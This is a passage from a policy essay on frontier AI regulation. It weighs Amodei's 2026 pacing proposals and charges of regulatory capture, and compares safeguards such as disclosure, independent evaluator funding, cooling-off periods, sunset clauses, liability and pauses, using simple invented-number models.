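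Sacks is right that no law forces either company to train its next model on schedule. But a company that slows down alone may lose its lead to one that doesn't, and the public gains little if the less careful company takes over. Sacks answered that the two leaders should agree not to build superintelligence. That is hard to reconcile with his demand that they stop asking for relief from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products. Each could legally slow down on its own, but neither could then rely on the other to do the same. Other companies may matter too, since Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that only a few months usually separate the leading American developers.

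Lawsuits are also a weak deterrent against a disaster large enough to bankrupt the company.

### The antitrust exemption

Amodei wanted the government to issue a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law for certain safety conversations. The American Conservative, which quotes him, says this would create a cartel. It compares the proposal to a 1930s plan by Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, for trade associations that would keep prices high. Swope's plan covered only companies with at least 50 employees, which the magazine likens to a threshold for frontier AI companies. The plan influenced the National Recovery Administration, the New Deal agency that let industries write their own codes of competition.

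The magazine also suggests a financial motive. Leading AI companies spend enormous sums on training because each fears falling behind, and a joint slowdown would let them all spend less without that fear. The usual reply, that Amodei's rules would spare small companies, doesn't rule out this motive, which is plausible even if no start-up is near the frontier. But the only evidence for it is that a slowdown would suit the companies' finances. Swope wanted to keep prices up, whereas Amodei's plan would leave the companies free to compete on price with their existing models. Customers could still lose, because better models would reach them later.

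The law already allows some of the conversations Amodei described. In 2014 the American antitrust authorities said properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose a way to structure safety talks instead. An exemption would matter more for agreements between companies on when to train or release models, but it would also be most dangerous there. Companies wouldn't need such an agreement if the law set the pace.

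### The proposals of 30 November 2026

Amodei moved in that direction in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), in which he outlined five principles for a law. Diario TI and Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a column hostile to the plan, summarise them in much the same way:

| Principle | What the law would do |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | make companies assess each new frontier model before they train it or use it internally, as well as before release, and report serious incidents |
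| Testing and auditing | have officials or licensed private bodies test for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and other national security risks; let the government block release, training or internal use if the risk is unacceptable |
| Embedded evaluators | give outsiders, from the government or licensed by it, access like an employee's at every frontier company |
| Speed limit | forbid companies to use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models for "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" |
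| Pacing | have a qualified agency set capability thresholds, and block models that pass them without matching safety and security measures |

The speed limit targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human involvement. Without a delay, a company could use a new model to develop the next one as soon as training ended. The waiting period would give people time to examine the new model first. Companies could probably still use the model for alignment and security research during the wait, and an agency could lengthen the period substantially.

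The fifth principle would give the government more power than a rule against imminent dangers, because an agency could stop a model for being too capable for its safeguards. Amodei prefers this approach to a cap on computing power. He suggested CAISSI, the renamed federal testing centre, as the agency, but proposed no specific thresholds.

He added several conditions. The law should cover only frontier companies and set a minimum standard, leaving states free to go further in most areas. Complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. He also wanted controls on chip exports to keep China from catching up while American companies waited. He still rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

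Anthropic also announced that it had postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model for research aimed at making later models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company used the delay to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 internal security issues.

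Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a rival proposal. According to Diario TI, it relies on standards that companies agree on among themselves and gives the government no specific role.

### How much a waiting period would slow things down

In September Amodei hoped that pacing might gain "an extra year or two" for alignment work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested the November rule in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and Anthropic's 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

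These figures depend on one model of a process that nobody has observed, so the exact number of days means little. The mechanism is more convincing, because it holds whenever successive AI models are close in ability. A longer wait, or a rule that also limited the use of existing AI models for this research, would slow progress more.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day promise hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that Claude might reach a critical level of capability after six more generations. Even if all research stopped during each wait, the waits would add only 6 × 14 = 84 days.

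Hot Air raises the opposite concern, that the rules would bind American companies while Chinese ones caught up. It reports that a Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was only 0.6 points behind GPT-6 Astra on one index in November. A four-month delay would use up more than half of the seven-month average lead that Epoch AI estimated in January. Legislators therefore can't lengthen the delay much without better chip controls or an agreement with China.

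### A ban instead

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. According to Common Dreams (2026), their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules were in place. Sanders compared the situation to driving towards a cliff, where easing off the accelerator isn't enough.

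Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, doubted the milder approach on technical grounds. They argued that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become, so a regulator that judges models one at a time will approve some it should have blocked. They warned that companies could then continue to take the same risks with official approval. The AI Now researchers had the same fear about weak disclosure rules, but Westover and Sheffield were discussing a much stronger law.

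Their point counts against any system of approvals, including the aviation-style testing Amodei proposed in June. It counts less against the waiting period, which applies automatically, without anyone having to judge whether a model is safe. A ban doesn't fully avoid the problem either, because officials would still have to decide which models surpass human abilities, preferably before anyone finished training them.

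The temporary pause is also open to suspicion of capture because it could protect the leading companies, even though it would forbid what they are trying to build. They could keep selling their current models while nobody was allowed to develop a better one, and they would have strong reason to influence the federal rules that ended the pause.

### Reverse regulatory capture

A company can also exploit the fear of capture. In "reverse regulatory capture", opponents of a rule call it capture to stop it, when they really object because they would lose money or power. The tactic works because the accusation is easy to make and hard to disprove. A critic can cite a company's support for a safety rule as evidence of capture, or say that the rule would ruin the industry if every company opposes it.

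Sacks has interests of his own. He is a venture capitalist who co-founded Craft Ventures, which invests in technology companies, and he advises an administration that has fought state AI laws. Companies with other business models also have reasons to oppose regulation. Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, so a slower pace of training could reduce its sales. Developers of open-weight models could lose customers if a law made them harder to release. Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups, helps fund political committees that favour light regulation.

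This means that people who look for Amodei's financial motives should also look for those of his opponents, though it doesn't show that Sacks is insincere or wrong. Supporters of regulation can also misuse the idea by dismissing every warning about capture as propaganda for a rival company. But many people who warn of capture want more regulation. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to supply the solution.

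### What would count as evidence of sincerity

A public call for regulation is weak evidence of sincerity because it costs a company little and brings good publicity. Suppose, with invented figures, that an observer at first thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or self-serving. If 90 percent of sincere companies and 60 percent of self-serving ones would publish such a call, then after reading it the observer should put the chance of sincerity at

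0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%

If the company instead campaigned for a bill that would cost it its lead, which perhaps 70 percent of sincere companies but only 10 percent of self-serving ones would do, the chance would be

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.1) ≈ 88%

The most informative actions are therefore those a self-serving company would avoid. Such a company would prefer rules whose costs fall mostly on its rivals and laws that shield it from lawsuits. It would not follow a costly rule before its competitors had to, and it would drop its support once the rule began to hurt it. These predictions give four tests of Anthropic's support for the November proposals.

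The proposals would take Anthropic time and money and, as described, would leave small companies alone, which is consistent with the company being sincere. But Hot Air relays a charge that sample legislation Anthropic circulated in Congress defined frontier models as those trained with at least 10^25 computing operations, while today's leading models use about 10^27. If so, the draft would cover models trained with a hundredth of the leaders' computing power, and the fixed costs of compliance would weigh most on smaller developers. The draft's effect would depend on whether it also had a revenue test, as California's law does. There is also a safety argument for a low threshold, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing power.

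How much the waiting period would hurt the leading company depends on how the law defines a "significantly more capable" model. Suppose Anthropic finishes a model on 1 March and a rival finishes an equally good one on 1 May. If both must wait 60 days, Anthropic can start using its model for research on 30 April and the rival on 30 June, so Anthropic keeps its two-month lead. If only models that advance the frontier must wait, the rival can start on 1 May, and Anthropic's lead shrinks to one day. The result of this test is therefore ambiguous until somebody writes the definition.

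**Whether the company accepts liability.** Sacks accused the companies of wanting an approval process that would override product liability. The November text contradicts him, at least for Anthropic. In passages that thezvi quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says that regulation should not weaken existing liability and that companies should pay for harm caused by their failure to take reasonable care. This is the clearest evidence in Anthropic's favour, although Amodei asks for no new liability, and victims would usually still have to prove that the company was careless.

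**Whether the company binds itself first.** Anthropic has committed to a 14-day wait, less than a quarter of the 60-day minimum it wants the law to impose. One reasonable explanation is that a company that waited 60 days alone could fall behind without slowing its competitors, which is also the main argument for a law. But a self-serving company would offer the same explanation, so the short wait is weak evidence either way about Anthropic's motives.

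Outsiders also can't easily check the delay in training. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that only Anthropic knew the original date and that Anthropic decides when its safety work is good enough to resume. The company mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share offering, filed on 26 October, which makes the claim more credible because a company can face legal penalties for a false statement in a prospectus. It also warned investors that safety measures might slow it relative to competitors. Yet its share price rose by 7 or 8 percent on the morning Amodei published his essay, so investors don't seem to have expected the delay to hurt the company much. Some of that rise may have come from funds that had to buy the shares that day because of a stock index change.

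Anthropic has made a larger sacrifice before, if Amodei is right that it probably lost much of a several-month lead by holding back its Mythos model from February to June 2026.

One sign of a company's motives is whether it keeps its position when the rule hurts it. saanyaojha argues in *Dario's Treebeard Problem* that Amodei made the same case when OpenAI was ahead, while Anthropic was catching up, and after Anthropic took the lead. He was also working on AI risks in 2016, before Anthropic existed. This is good evidence that he is worried about AI, but someone who is worried can still lobby for convenient rules.

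Anthropic's lobbying record is less consistent. Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at LawAI, a legal think tank, agreed with much of the November essay. But he said the only federal bill Anthropic had supported was an industry draft from October. According to Common Dreams, that draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if the model threatened imminent catastrophic harm. If that description is accurate, the draft was weaker than what Amodei asked for in June and contradicted his November request. Supporting such a draft is also much closer to the behaviour the AI Now researchers predicted than to what Sacks alleged.

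Bullock went further, saying that everything about Anthropic's past lobbying fits a company that wants as little democratic oversight as possible. That is too strong, because Anthropic supported the disclosure laws in three states. But those laws cost the company little, so its support doesn't show how it would respond to an expensive bill. Bullock says people at Anthropic now tend to call the October draft a mistake, but he doesn't believe them. On this test, the burden of proof is now on Anthropic.

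OpenAI has been less consistent. Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, and Tech Policy Press notes that the company was lobbying against a California safety bill 15 months later. In 2025 it proposed that any federal requirements be voluntary. It then asked for mandatory rules in September 2026 and proposed standards set by companies in November. Some of this could reflect objections to particular bills, and OpenAI may see company standards as an addition to mandatory rules. But its changes in position also closely followed the political mood.

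### Why motive doesn't settle whether a rule is good

Even if Amodei wanted a waiting period only to protect Anthropic's lead, it would slow recursive self-improvement by the same number of days. Gould and Bostock could estimate its effect without judging his character, and their estimate is a better reason to doubt the rule than his wealth is. Good intentions at Anthropic also wouldn't make the rule work if 14 days is too short for anyone to find a dangerous flaw.

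It also matters little who first proposed a rule. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argues that "capture" is the wrong word because big business originated the rules and so never had to capture them. Even if that is the wrong word, the public loses only if the company's influence makes the rule worse than it would otherwise have been.

A company's motives are more useful for predicting what it will do where outsiders can't easily follow, such as in the definitions and exceptions of a long bill. Legislators who distrust Anthropic can accept the waiting period and still check whether the bill's computing threshold covers small developers, whether the bill overrides state laws, and on what grounds the government may block a model. Critics say Anthropic's drafts fell short on all three.

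Bullock proposed that somebody write the strong federal bill Amodei described and ask Anthropic to say publicly whether the company supports it. Its answer would be much better evidence of its motives than another essay, and legislators would have a bill they could judge for themselves.

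## Rule designs meant to limit capture

Legislators can rarely be sure what a company wants, but they can write rules that are harder to bend. Carpenter and Moss argue that this is worth trying, because capture is a matter of degree and safeguards can limit it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule would prevent $10 billion of harm a year and costs $3 billion to follow. If industry influence removes 80 percent of the benefit, the rule's yearly value to the public is

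10 × 0.2 − 3 = −$1 billion

This is strong capture, since the public would do better without the rule. If a safeguard reduces the lost benefit to 60 percent, the value becomes

10 × 0.4 − 3 = +$1 billion

and the rule is worth keeping, even though industry still has far too much influence over it.

The case studies in their book are evidence that agencies can resist capture. They are weaker evidence about which safeguard to choose, because an agency usually has several at once, and nobody can observe the same agency without them.

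### Remedies for each kind of influence

Wei and colleagues matched possible remedies to the channels of influence they had asked experts about:

| Channel | Suggested remedies |
|---|---|
| Lobbying, donations, public relations, media | more disclosure; stronger civil society organisations |
| Revolving door | stricter conflict-of-interest reviews; AI training for ethics offices; better pay and conditions for regulators |
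| Agenda-setting and control of information | earlier access for outsiders; help for consumers to take part; duties to report to regulators |
| Influence on academics | independent funding; careers outside industry; access to computing power and data |
| Influence on auditors and standards bodies | independent funding |
| Deliberate delay; deference and social ties | none yet, more research needed |

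They call these suggestions preliminary, and the experts they interviewed had doubts about several. Most thought disclosure would not be enough to restrain industry. One thought mandatory disclosure of meetings with lobbyists would help only slightly, and another had attended dinners that stretched the limits on gifts as far as possible. A more hopeful expert said the American disclosure laws on lobbying and foreign agents work because officials enforce them strictly.

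Wei and colleagues' broadest recommendation is to build technical capacity outside industry. An official who can test a model doesn't have to rely on the company's claims about it. They also mention watchdogs, public advocates and independent review of proposed rules. Independent review can backfire if it covers only new rules, because it makes it harder for an active regulator to act and misses a captured regulator that does nothing.

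### Publishing capabilities and safety arguments

Public reporting makes it harder for companies to influence policy by withholding information. In the discussion of Tabarrok's essay, Kokotajlo explained why he wanted developers to publish their arguments that a model is safe, as well as its capabilities. A company might have no better argument than that it trained the model on human ratings and has seen no evidence of deception. Publishing that argument would let everyone see how weak it is. Publication works even when the regulator is timid, because rival companies, researchers and journalists can also read what the company publishes.

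METR's criticism of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows that outsiders can find gaps in a published safety argument. But the duty to publish needs enforcement. More than half of the clinical trial sponsors in one sample broke the reporting rule for the American trial database.

Companies may also learn to produce good figures without making their models safer. Mehta (2026) adapts post-2008 banking rules to AI in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* and considers this problem the most important structural weakness of such a system. One of the proposed measures multiplies the computing power used to train a model by two scores between 0 and 1, one for how autonomously the model acts and one for how widely people use it. A company that scored its model's autonomy at 0.4 instead of 0.8 would halve the reported risk without changing the model.

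Banks must hold capital in proportion to their risk-weighted assets, and some may use their own models to set the weights. Under the latest international rules, a bank that does so must count at least 72.5 percent of the figure produced by the standard method. If the standard method puts its risk-weighted assets at $100 billion and its own model puts them at $50 billion, it must count $72.5 billion. Mehta similarly wants AI developers to publish both their own estimate and one from standard tables, so that anyone can see the gap. This is a sensible precaution, but nobody has yet agreed on what the standard tables for AI should contain.

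Reporting costs little compared with other rules, but publishing the reports can help competitors and attackers. Mehta would exclude model weights, user data and commercially sensitive details from the reports his system collects. Each omission makes readers more dependent on the judgment of whoever decided what to leave out.

### Independent money for evaluators and researchers

The best evidence for independent funding is the experiment in Gujarat, where auditors became much more honest once they drew fixed fees from a common pool and faced rechecks. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a similar pool for AI. All participating companies would pay into it, and an independent body would administer it. Under their proposal, the person with authority to stop a training run or release would not report to the company's chief executive. They cite NASA, where a team with its own managers and budget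 checks software that could endanger astronauts.

Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how a partial version of their design could fail. A company could accept evaluators paid from a pool, then add exceptions to the access contract until the exceptions covered everything important. It could also agree to a power to stop training but define the trigger so narrowly that nobody could use it. They suggest asking who can dismiss the evaluators and who pays their pensions.

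American bank regulation shows that collecting fees from the whole industry doesn't guarantee independence. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the Office of Thrift Supervision relied on fees from the savings banks it supervised, and Washington Mutual alone supplied more than a tenth of its income. Banks could also change regulators by changing their legal form, and the large mortgage lender Countrywide switched to the office's supervision in 2007. Congress voted to abolish the office in 2010.

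An AI fund would have even fewer payers. If six companies paid equal shares and one left, the evaluators would lose 17 percent of their income. The levy therefore has to be compulsory, and companies must not be able to choose who receives it. Regulatory markets have the same problem, because companies choose which licensed private regulator to use.

Independent money could also reduce academics' dependence on companies. One of Wei's experts considered public investment in AI infrastructure a significant remedy. Training a frontier model with public money would be expensive, but researchers could study open-weight models for much less. Public funding, though, makes academics dependent on government. In 2026 the White House stopped its own testing centre from publishing assessments, and a government could cut the budget of a university laboratory whose findings it disliked. Researchers with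 several unrelated funders would be less vulnerable to pressure from companies or governments.

### Officials' pay and later jobs

A cooling-off period bars officials from joining companies they regulated until some time after they leave government. It addresses the worry that people writing AI rules will avoid antagonising possible future employers. Wei and colleagues cite research on American patent examiners by Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann that offers unusually direct evidence for this worry. The examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them and were more lenient towards other likely employers. AI regulators will make fewer decisions than patent examiners, and more publicly, so favouritism may be easier to spot, but each decision could be worth far more to a company.

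The cost falls mainly on recruitment. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI expert could earn $1 million a year at a frontier company and $200,000 elsewhere. A two-year cooling-off period would cost that person

2 × ($1,000,000 − $200,000) = $1.6 million

To make up for this, the government would have to add $400,000 to the salary in each year of a four-year appointment. Few governments would agree to that, and without the extra pay the ban would discourage many of the people a technical agency needs most.

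A narrower rule would let former officials work for AI companies but not lobby their old agency or handle matters they had decided. This is cheaper, but officials would still have much of the incentive to favor the companies, because the companies could still hire them. Alternatively, the ban on taking such jobs could apply only to the few officials who decide whether a company may release a model, and the government could pay them until the ban ends.

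Someone also has to check compliance. One of Wei's experts said that reviews of conflicts of interest are less rigorous for AI than for older industries, because ethics offices don't know what people in different AI jobs do. Training those offices would cost little and make any cooling-off rule easier to enforce.

### Who brings evidence to regulators

Giving civil society groups and academics access to policymakers helps prevent companies from controlling what officials know. A policy executive at a European think tank told Wei and colleagues that the timing of this access matters, because whoever takes part before a draft exists can shape how officials understand the problem. By the time a government asks the public for comments, it may already have dropped the options that industry dislikes.

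Public comments at least leave a record of who told officials what. Tran and colleagues found that comments from businesses cited fewer sources than those from universities or civil society groups. They looked only at AI-related proposals and requests for information that had led to a government response, such as a report or guidance. These had drawn 13,698 comments. The researchers removed duplicates from mass campaigns, files they couldn't read and comments shorter than two pages, which left 2,664 to analyse. Most of the short comments came from individuals.

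The researchers used a language model to extract the citations. In test documents, it found between 81 and 90 percent of the citations they had marked by hand, depending on the citation format. They sorted the sources into websites, research articles, government documents and legal sources, and compared commenters while controlling for comment length, organisation and proposal.

Businesses relied mostly on websites. For every 100 websites they cited, the model predicts about 17 research articles, 32 government documents and six legal sources. In comments of the same length, universities cited research about eight times as often as businesses. Civil society groups cited every kind of source two to three times as often.

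The researchers had expected businesses to cite their own work more than other commenters did, but found no reliable difference. Slightly over half of the 779 commenters cited their own work at least once, and 38 of them produced 55 percent of all such citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. When businesses cited their own research, 64 percent of the papers had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5 percent for universities.

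These results support keeping the comment process open, because companies are not the only ones who can supply evidence about AI. In a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, which Tran and colleagues cite, respondents said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. But a comment can cite many sources and still be one-sided, and Tran and colleagues did not examine how commenters used their sources. They also classified commenters by employer, so a professor with a grant from Google counts as a university commenter, and the evidence may be less independent than it seems. Requiring commenters to name their funders would help officials judge that independence and would take almost no effort.

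Wider participation takes time, which Wei and colleagues see as a serious problem when regulating a technology that changes so fast. A legislature could consult widely on the main duties and let a technical agency revise the tests more quickly, provided the agency publicly disclosed who had advised it.

### Expiry dates and scheduled review

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. It is meant to stop an outdated or captured rule from surviving simply because nobody repeals it. The 1978 law that deregulated American airlines, for example, set dates on which the Civil Aeronautics Board would lose its powers, and the Board closed at the start of 1985.

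Mehta recommends sunset clauses for a different reason. Companies might agree to report to a trustworthy government, but a later, hostile one could use the reports to coerce or punish them. If legislators have to vote every few years to renew the law, they get regular chances to stop that.

But an expiry date also helps people who want no rule. In 2023 an American programme for protecting chemical plants against terrorists lapsed because the Senate did not renew it, although the House had voted almost unanimously for renewal. An AI company that could never persuade a majority to repeal a safety law might find it much easier to delay a vote on renewing it.

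Sunset clauses suit dangerous official powers, such as inspecting private computers or blocking models, better than they suit basic duties to report and test. For those duties, legislators can schedule reviews without making the law expire. Mehta would revise his reporting forms at least once a year, with a faster procedure for new dangers. A review keeps a rule up to date only if somebody acts on it, and the yearly reports planned in Illinois leave that to the legislature. An agency could update a computing threshold itself, though companies would then have a reason to lobby it every year.

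### Liability in place of approval

Another option is to let companies release models without a licence and make them pay for any harm the models cause. Start-ups would not have to wait for approval, and large companies would have no licensing agency to influence. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* imagines a safety researcher who has to work on an agency's requirements instead of the dangers that worry her. Liability would avoid this by giving her employer, which knows more about its model than any official does, a financial reason to let her look for whatever is most likely to hurt people.

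That reason weakens as the possible harm grows, because a company can't pay out more than it is worth. Victims also have to show what caused their injuries, which could be impossible if a terrorist used one of several similar chatbots to plan an attack. Liability works best for harms that a company can afford to pay for and that are easy to trace to its product.

Compulsory insurance could somewhat extend the reach of liability. An insurer would inspect a developer before selling it a policy and charge more if the developer was careless. But no insurer could pay for a global catastrophe, and the government would have to decide how much cover to require.

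Industry can shape liability law too. Since 1957 the Price-Anderson Act has required American nuclear operators to carry insurance and share the cost of a large accident, but it caps what they owe. Congress passed it for ten years to help a young industry and has kept renewing it, most recently until 2065. AI companies could ask for a similar cap, or for a defence like the one that California's SB 813 would have given certified developers. Replacing approval with liability would be a bad trade if the companies later obtained protection from lawsuits. Legislators can also keep both approval and liability, as Amodei proposed in November.

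### Simple and detailed rules

Each of these safeguards adds provisions to a law, and a longer law gives lobbyists more to work on. For Kokotajlo, the appeal of a pause was that it would be harder to capture, although he thought some more complicated proposals were better and more politically feasible. A law based on evaluations has to define which models it covers, who tests them, what result counts as dangerous, what the developer must do about it and who decides whether that was enough. Suppose, with invented figures, that industry has a 5 percent chance of getting a serious loophole into any one provision, independently of the rest. The chance of at least one loophole is

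1 − 0.95^4 ≈ 19% for a rule with four provisions, and 1 − 0.95^40 ≈ 87% for a rule with 40.

In Carpenter and Moss's book, the political scientist Nolan McCarty argues that the more complex a field is, the more officials depend on companies for information, and the closer policy moves to what those companies want. Some supporters of a pause point out that it demands less technical skill from the government, because officials would have to find large training runs but not judge whether each model was safe.

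The calculation overstates the advantage of simple rules, because lobbyists would concentrate on the four provisions and a loophole in one of them could defeat the whole law. For example, a pause could exempt national security work, or define "advanced AI" as anything beyond what the leading companies already sell. It would also need terms for ending, which companies would have a strong incentive to influence. Kokotajlo has since set out a policy path for delaying superintelligence in *AI 2040: Plan A*, which he discussed on a Lawfare podcast. Any such plan has to specify how the delay starts, who checks it and what happens afterwards, so it can't be very simple.

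Banking offers some evidence for simple rules. In 2012 Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England reported that the first international agreement on bank capital had 30 pages and the third had 616. Among about 100 large banks, a plain ratio of capital to total assets had been a better guide to which would fail in the financial crisis than the risk-weighted ratio. Banks may have gamed the weights, or regulators may simply have been unlucky in choosing them. Regulators kept the detailed rules but added a minimum for the plain ratio, so that banks exploiting a loophole in the weights would still face a limit.

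The main argument against blunt rules is that they do more harm when they are wrong. If AI turns out to be much safer than people feared, a disclosure law will have created some needless paperwork, while a pause will have delayed every benefit of better models. In the same discussion, Matthew Barnett estimated the harm from a one-year pause using the share of the world's population that dies each year, about 0.7 percent. On that estimate, a pause would have to reduce the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.7 percentage points to be worth it for people alive today. This estimate depends on advanced AI preventing every death as soon as it arrives. If it prevented only a tenth of that year's deaths, the pause would need to reduce the risk by only 0.07 points.

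Kokotajlo accepted 0.7 percent as the threshold for people who care mostly about those now alive. He thought a one-year pause would easily exceed it, improving the odds by at least ten percentage points, if it began around the time AI reached human-level general ability. He also guessed that such a pause would bring about half the benefit of a ten-year pause. Barnett put the total risk at not much more than 10 percent, so he found it hard to see how any policy could reduce it by ten points.

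Kokotajlo's estimate depends on starting the pause at the right time, so somebody has to recognise when AI is close to that level. If officials decide by testing the models, they need the kind of evaluation regime that he expected companies to capture. A fixed start date would avoid this problem, but the pause might come years too early or too late.

### A pause, a disclosure law and a licensing agency

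The three kinds of rule have different weaknesses. The table assumes a one-country pause on training more capable models, a disclosure law that exempts small companies below a revenue threshold, and an agency that must approve each frontier model before release. The entries are judgements based on the evidence about each failure.

| Possible failure | Pause | Disclosure law | Licensing agency |
|---|---|---|---|
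| Shielding incumbents | serious, if leaders keep selling existing models while rivals may not catch up | slight | serious, because newcomers need approval and can least afford delay |
| Weakening by industry | few provisions to attack, but one exemption can ruin it | companies may report selectively | many definitions to attack, and pressure over every application |
| Captured auditors | limited, since inspectors mainly look for training runs | limited, though unchecked reports may mislead | serious, if approval relies on auditors whom developers choose |
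| Missing the danger | stops useful work too, and may leave existing models alone | forms may ask the wrong questions | safety staff may work on approval instead of unknown dangers |
| Displaced development | serious, unless other countries join | slight | moderate, and worse with long delays |
| Government incompetence or abuse | needs little technical skill but strong powers of inspection | needs little of either | needs great skill, and officials can favour or punish companies |
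| Cost if AI proves safer than feared | very high | low | moderate to high |

The disclosure law does best in most rows partly because it attempts the least. A company could publish an honest account of a dangerous model and release the model the next day. Legislators who want to prevent that could add a simple limit, such as a fixed waiting period before a company uses a new model to build the next one. Officials would still have to decide which models the limit covered, but companies could not shorten the wait by hiring a friendly auditor. If legislators also let an agency extend the wait, they could make that power expire after a few years but keep the reporting duties.

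## Weighing the risks of regulating against the risks of not regulating

A rule can have serious weaknesses and still leave people safer than they would be without it. Kokotajlo relied on this point in the 2024 discussion of Tabarrok's essay. He argued that regulation is worth trying despite its frequent failures, because worlds that don't regulate artificial general intelligence (AGI) are "even more doomed".

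Richard Ngo replied that he was generally against arguments of this form. He quoted a rule from the AI researcher Scott Garrabrant: "If you think everything is doomed, you should try not to mess anything up." Garrabrant reasons that if the pessimists are right, humanity probably loses anyway. The best hope is that they are wrong, and in that case they could ruin a situation that might have turned out well by taking big risks.

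Kokotajlo replied that he had said regulation often goes badly, not that it is terrible. He thought that by Ngo's standard we would also have to reject surgery on a patient who seems likely to die without it.

Surgeons usually know how often an operation kills the patient because they have performed it many times, but nobody has a similar record for rules on advanced AI. The comparison with surgery also doesn't justify every regulation, and Kokotajlo didn't claim that it did. He opposed increasing AI regulation in general and wanted only specific rules that he thought would work. He recalled telling Ngo that regulatory capture was the most likely outcome, and that this made him seriously question whether their work was helpful.

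### A simple model

A small model shows when each side is right. It is only an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. Let

- p be the risk of catastrophe without the rule
- b be the share of that risk the rule removes if it works
- q be the chance that the rule backfires
- h be the risk that a backfire adds.

The rule lowers the overall risk when

(1 − q) × b × p > q × h

Suppose a rule would remove a quarter of the risk (b = 0.25), has a 30 percent chance of backfiring (q = 0.3) and would add ten percentage points of risk if it did (h = 0.1). Someone who puts p at 0.8 compares

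0.7 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.14 with 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03

and favours the rule, which cuts the risk from 80 to 69 percent. Someone who puts p at 0.1 compares 0.0175 with 0.03 and opposes it, because it raises the risk from 10 to about 11 percent. They agree completely about how well the rule would work and how badly it might fail, but they reach opposite conclusions. The dividing line is at p = 0.03 / 0.175, or about 17 percent.

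Tabarrok wrote that concern about AI safety and calls for government control tend to go together but shouldn't. In this model they should, if people expect the same performance from government. Tabarrok expects much worse, and with b = 0.1 and q = 0.7, even the person with p = 0.8 compares 0.024 with 0.07 and opposes the rule. Someone who is very worried about AI can therefore consistently oppose regulation, but only if they are also very pessimistic about regulation.

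In the model, all catastrophes are equally bad. Rudi C, another participant in the 2024 discussion, considered human extinction preferable to a stagnant totalitarian state. Someone who thinks a backfire would be twice as bad as the catastrophe the rule is meant to prevent should double h, which moves the dividing line to about 34 percent.

### When a pessimist should hold back

Garrabrant's rule is consistent with the model once we consider why someone is pessimistic. The two seem to conflict because, in the model, greater pessimism always makes a regulation more attractive.

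Suppose a woman thinks there is a 78 percent chance that AI will destroy humanity whatever anyone does. She thinks there is a 22 percent chance that the problem is much easier and the risk is only 10 percent. Her overall estimate is

0.78 + 0.22 × 0.10 ≈ 80%

In the hopeless case, the rule can't change the outcome, even if it backfires. Her decision therefore depends only on the easier case, where she faces the same comparison as the person with p = 0.1. She should oppose the rule, even though her P(doom) is 80 percent.

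Kokotajlo thinks the danger from AI is severe but that regulation could reduce it. Garrabrant's rule suits someone who thinks AI will be catastrophic whatever regulators do, but who may be wrong because the danger is actually mild. Regulation would be useless if that person is right and could do harm if they are wrong. The two therefore disagree partly about whether rules could reduce the danger, which a single figure for P(doom) doesn't measure.

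Garrabrant also warned against "big unilateral risk-seeking actions". Campaigning for a disclosure law is hardly unilateral, since a legislature can amend or reject the law. His warning applies more strongly to drastic steps that a small group can take alone and nobody can reverse.

### Whether the two groups are still allies

Ngo suspected that people with a P(doom) of about 10 percent were no longer natural allies of people above 80 percent, because the rules that would satisfy the more pessimistic group might themselves cause a catastrophe. He wasn't sure how likely that was.

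The model helps explain his claim. For someone who starts at 80 percent, a sufficient rule has to remove almost all of the risk. That probably requires giving officials much stronger powers, which make a backfire more likely and more harmful. The table below compares four invented rules.

| Invented rule | b | q | h | Dividing line | Effect if p = 10% | Effect if p = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
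| Worldwide ban with strict enforcement | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 15% | risk rises 2.6 points | risk falls 35 points |
| Strict rule from the first example | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 17% | rises 1.3 points | falls 11 points |
| Same rule with safeguards | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3.5% | falls 1.4 points | falls 16 points |
| Disclosure law | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 2.2% | falls 0.7 points | falls 7 points |

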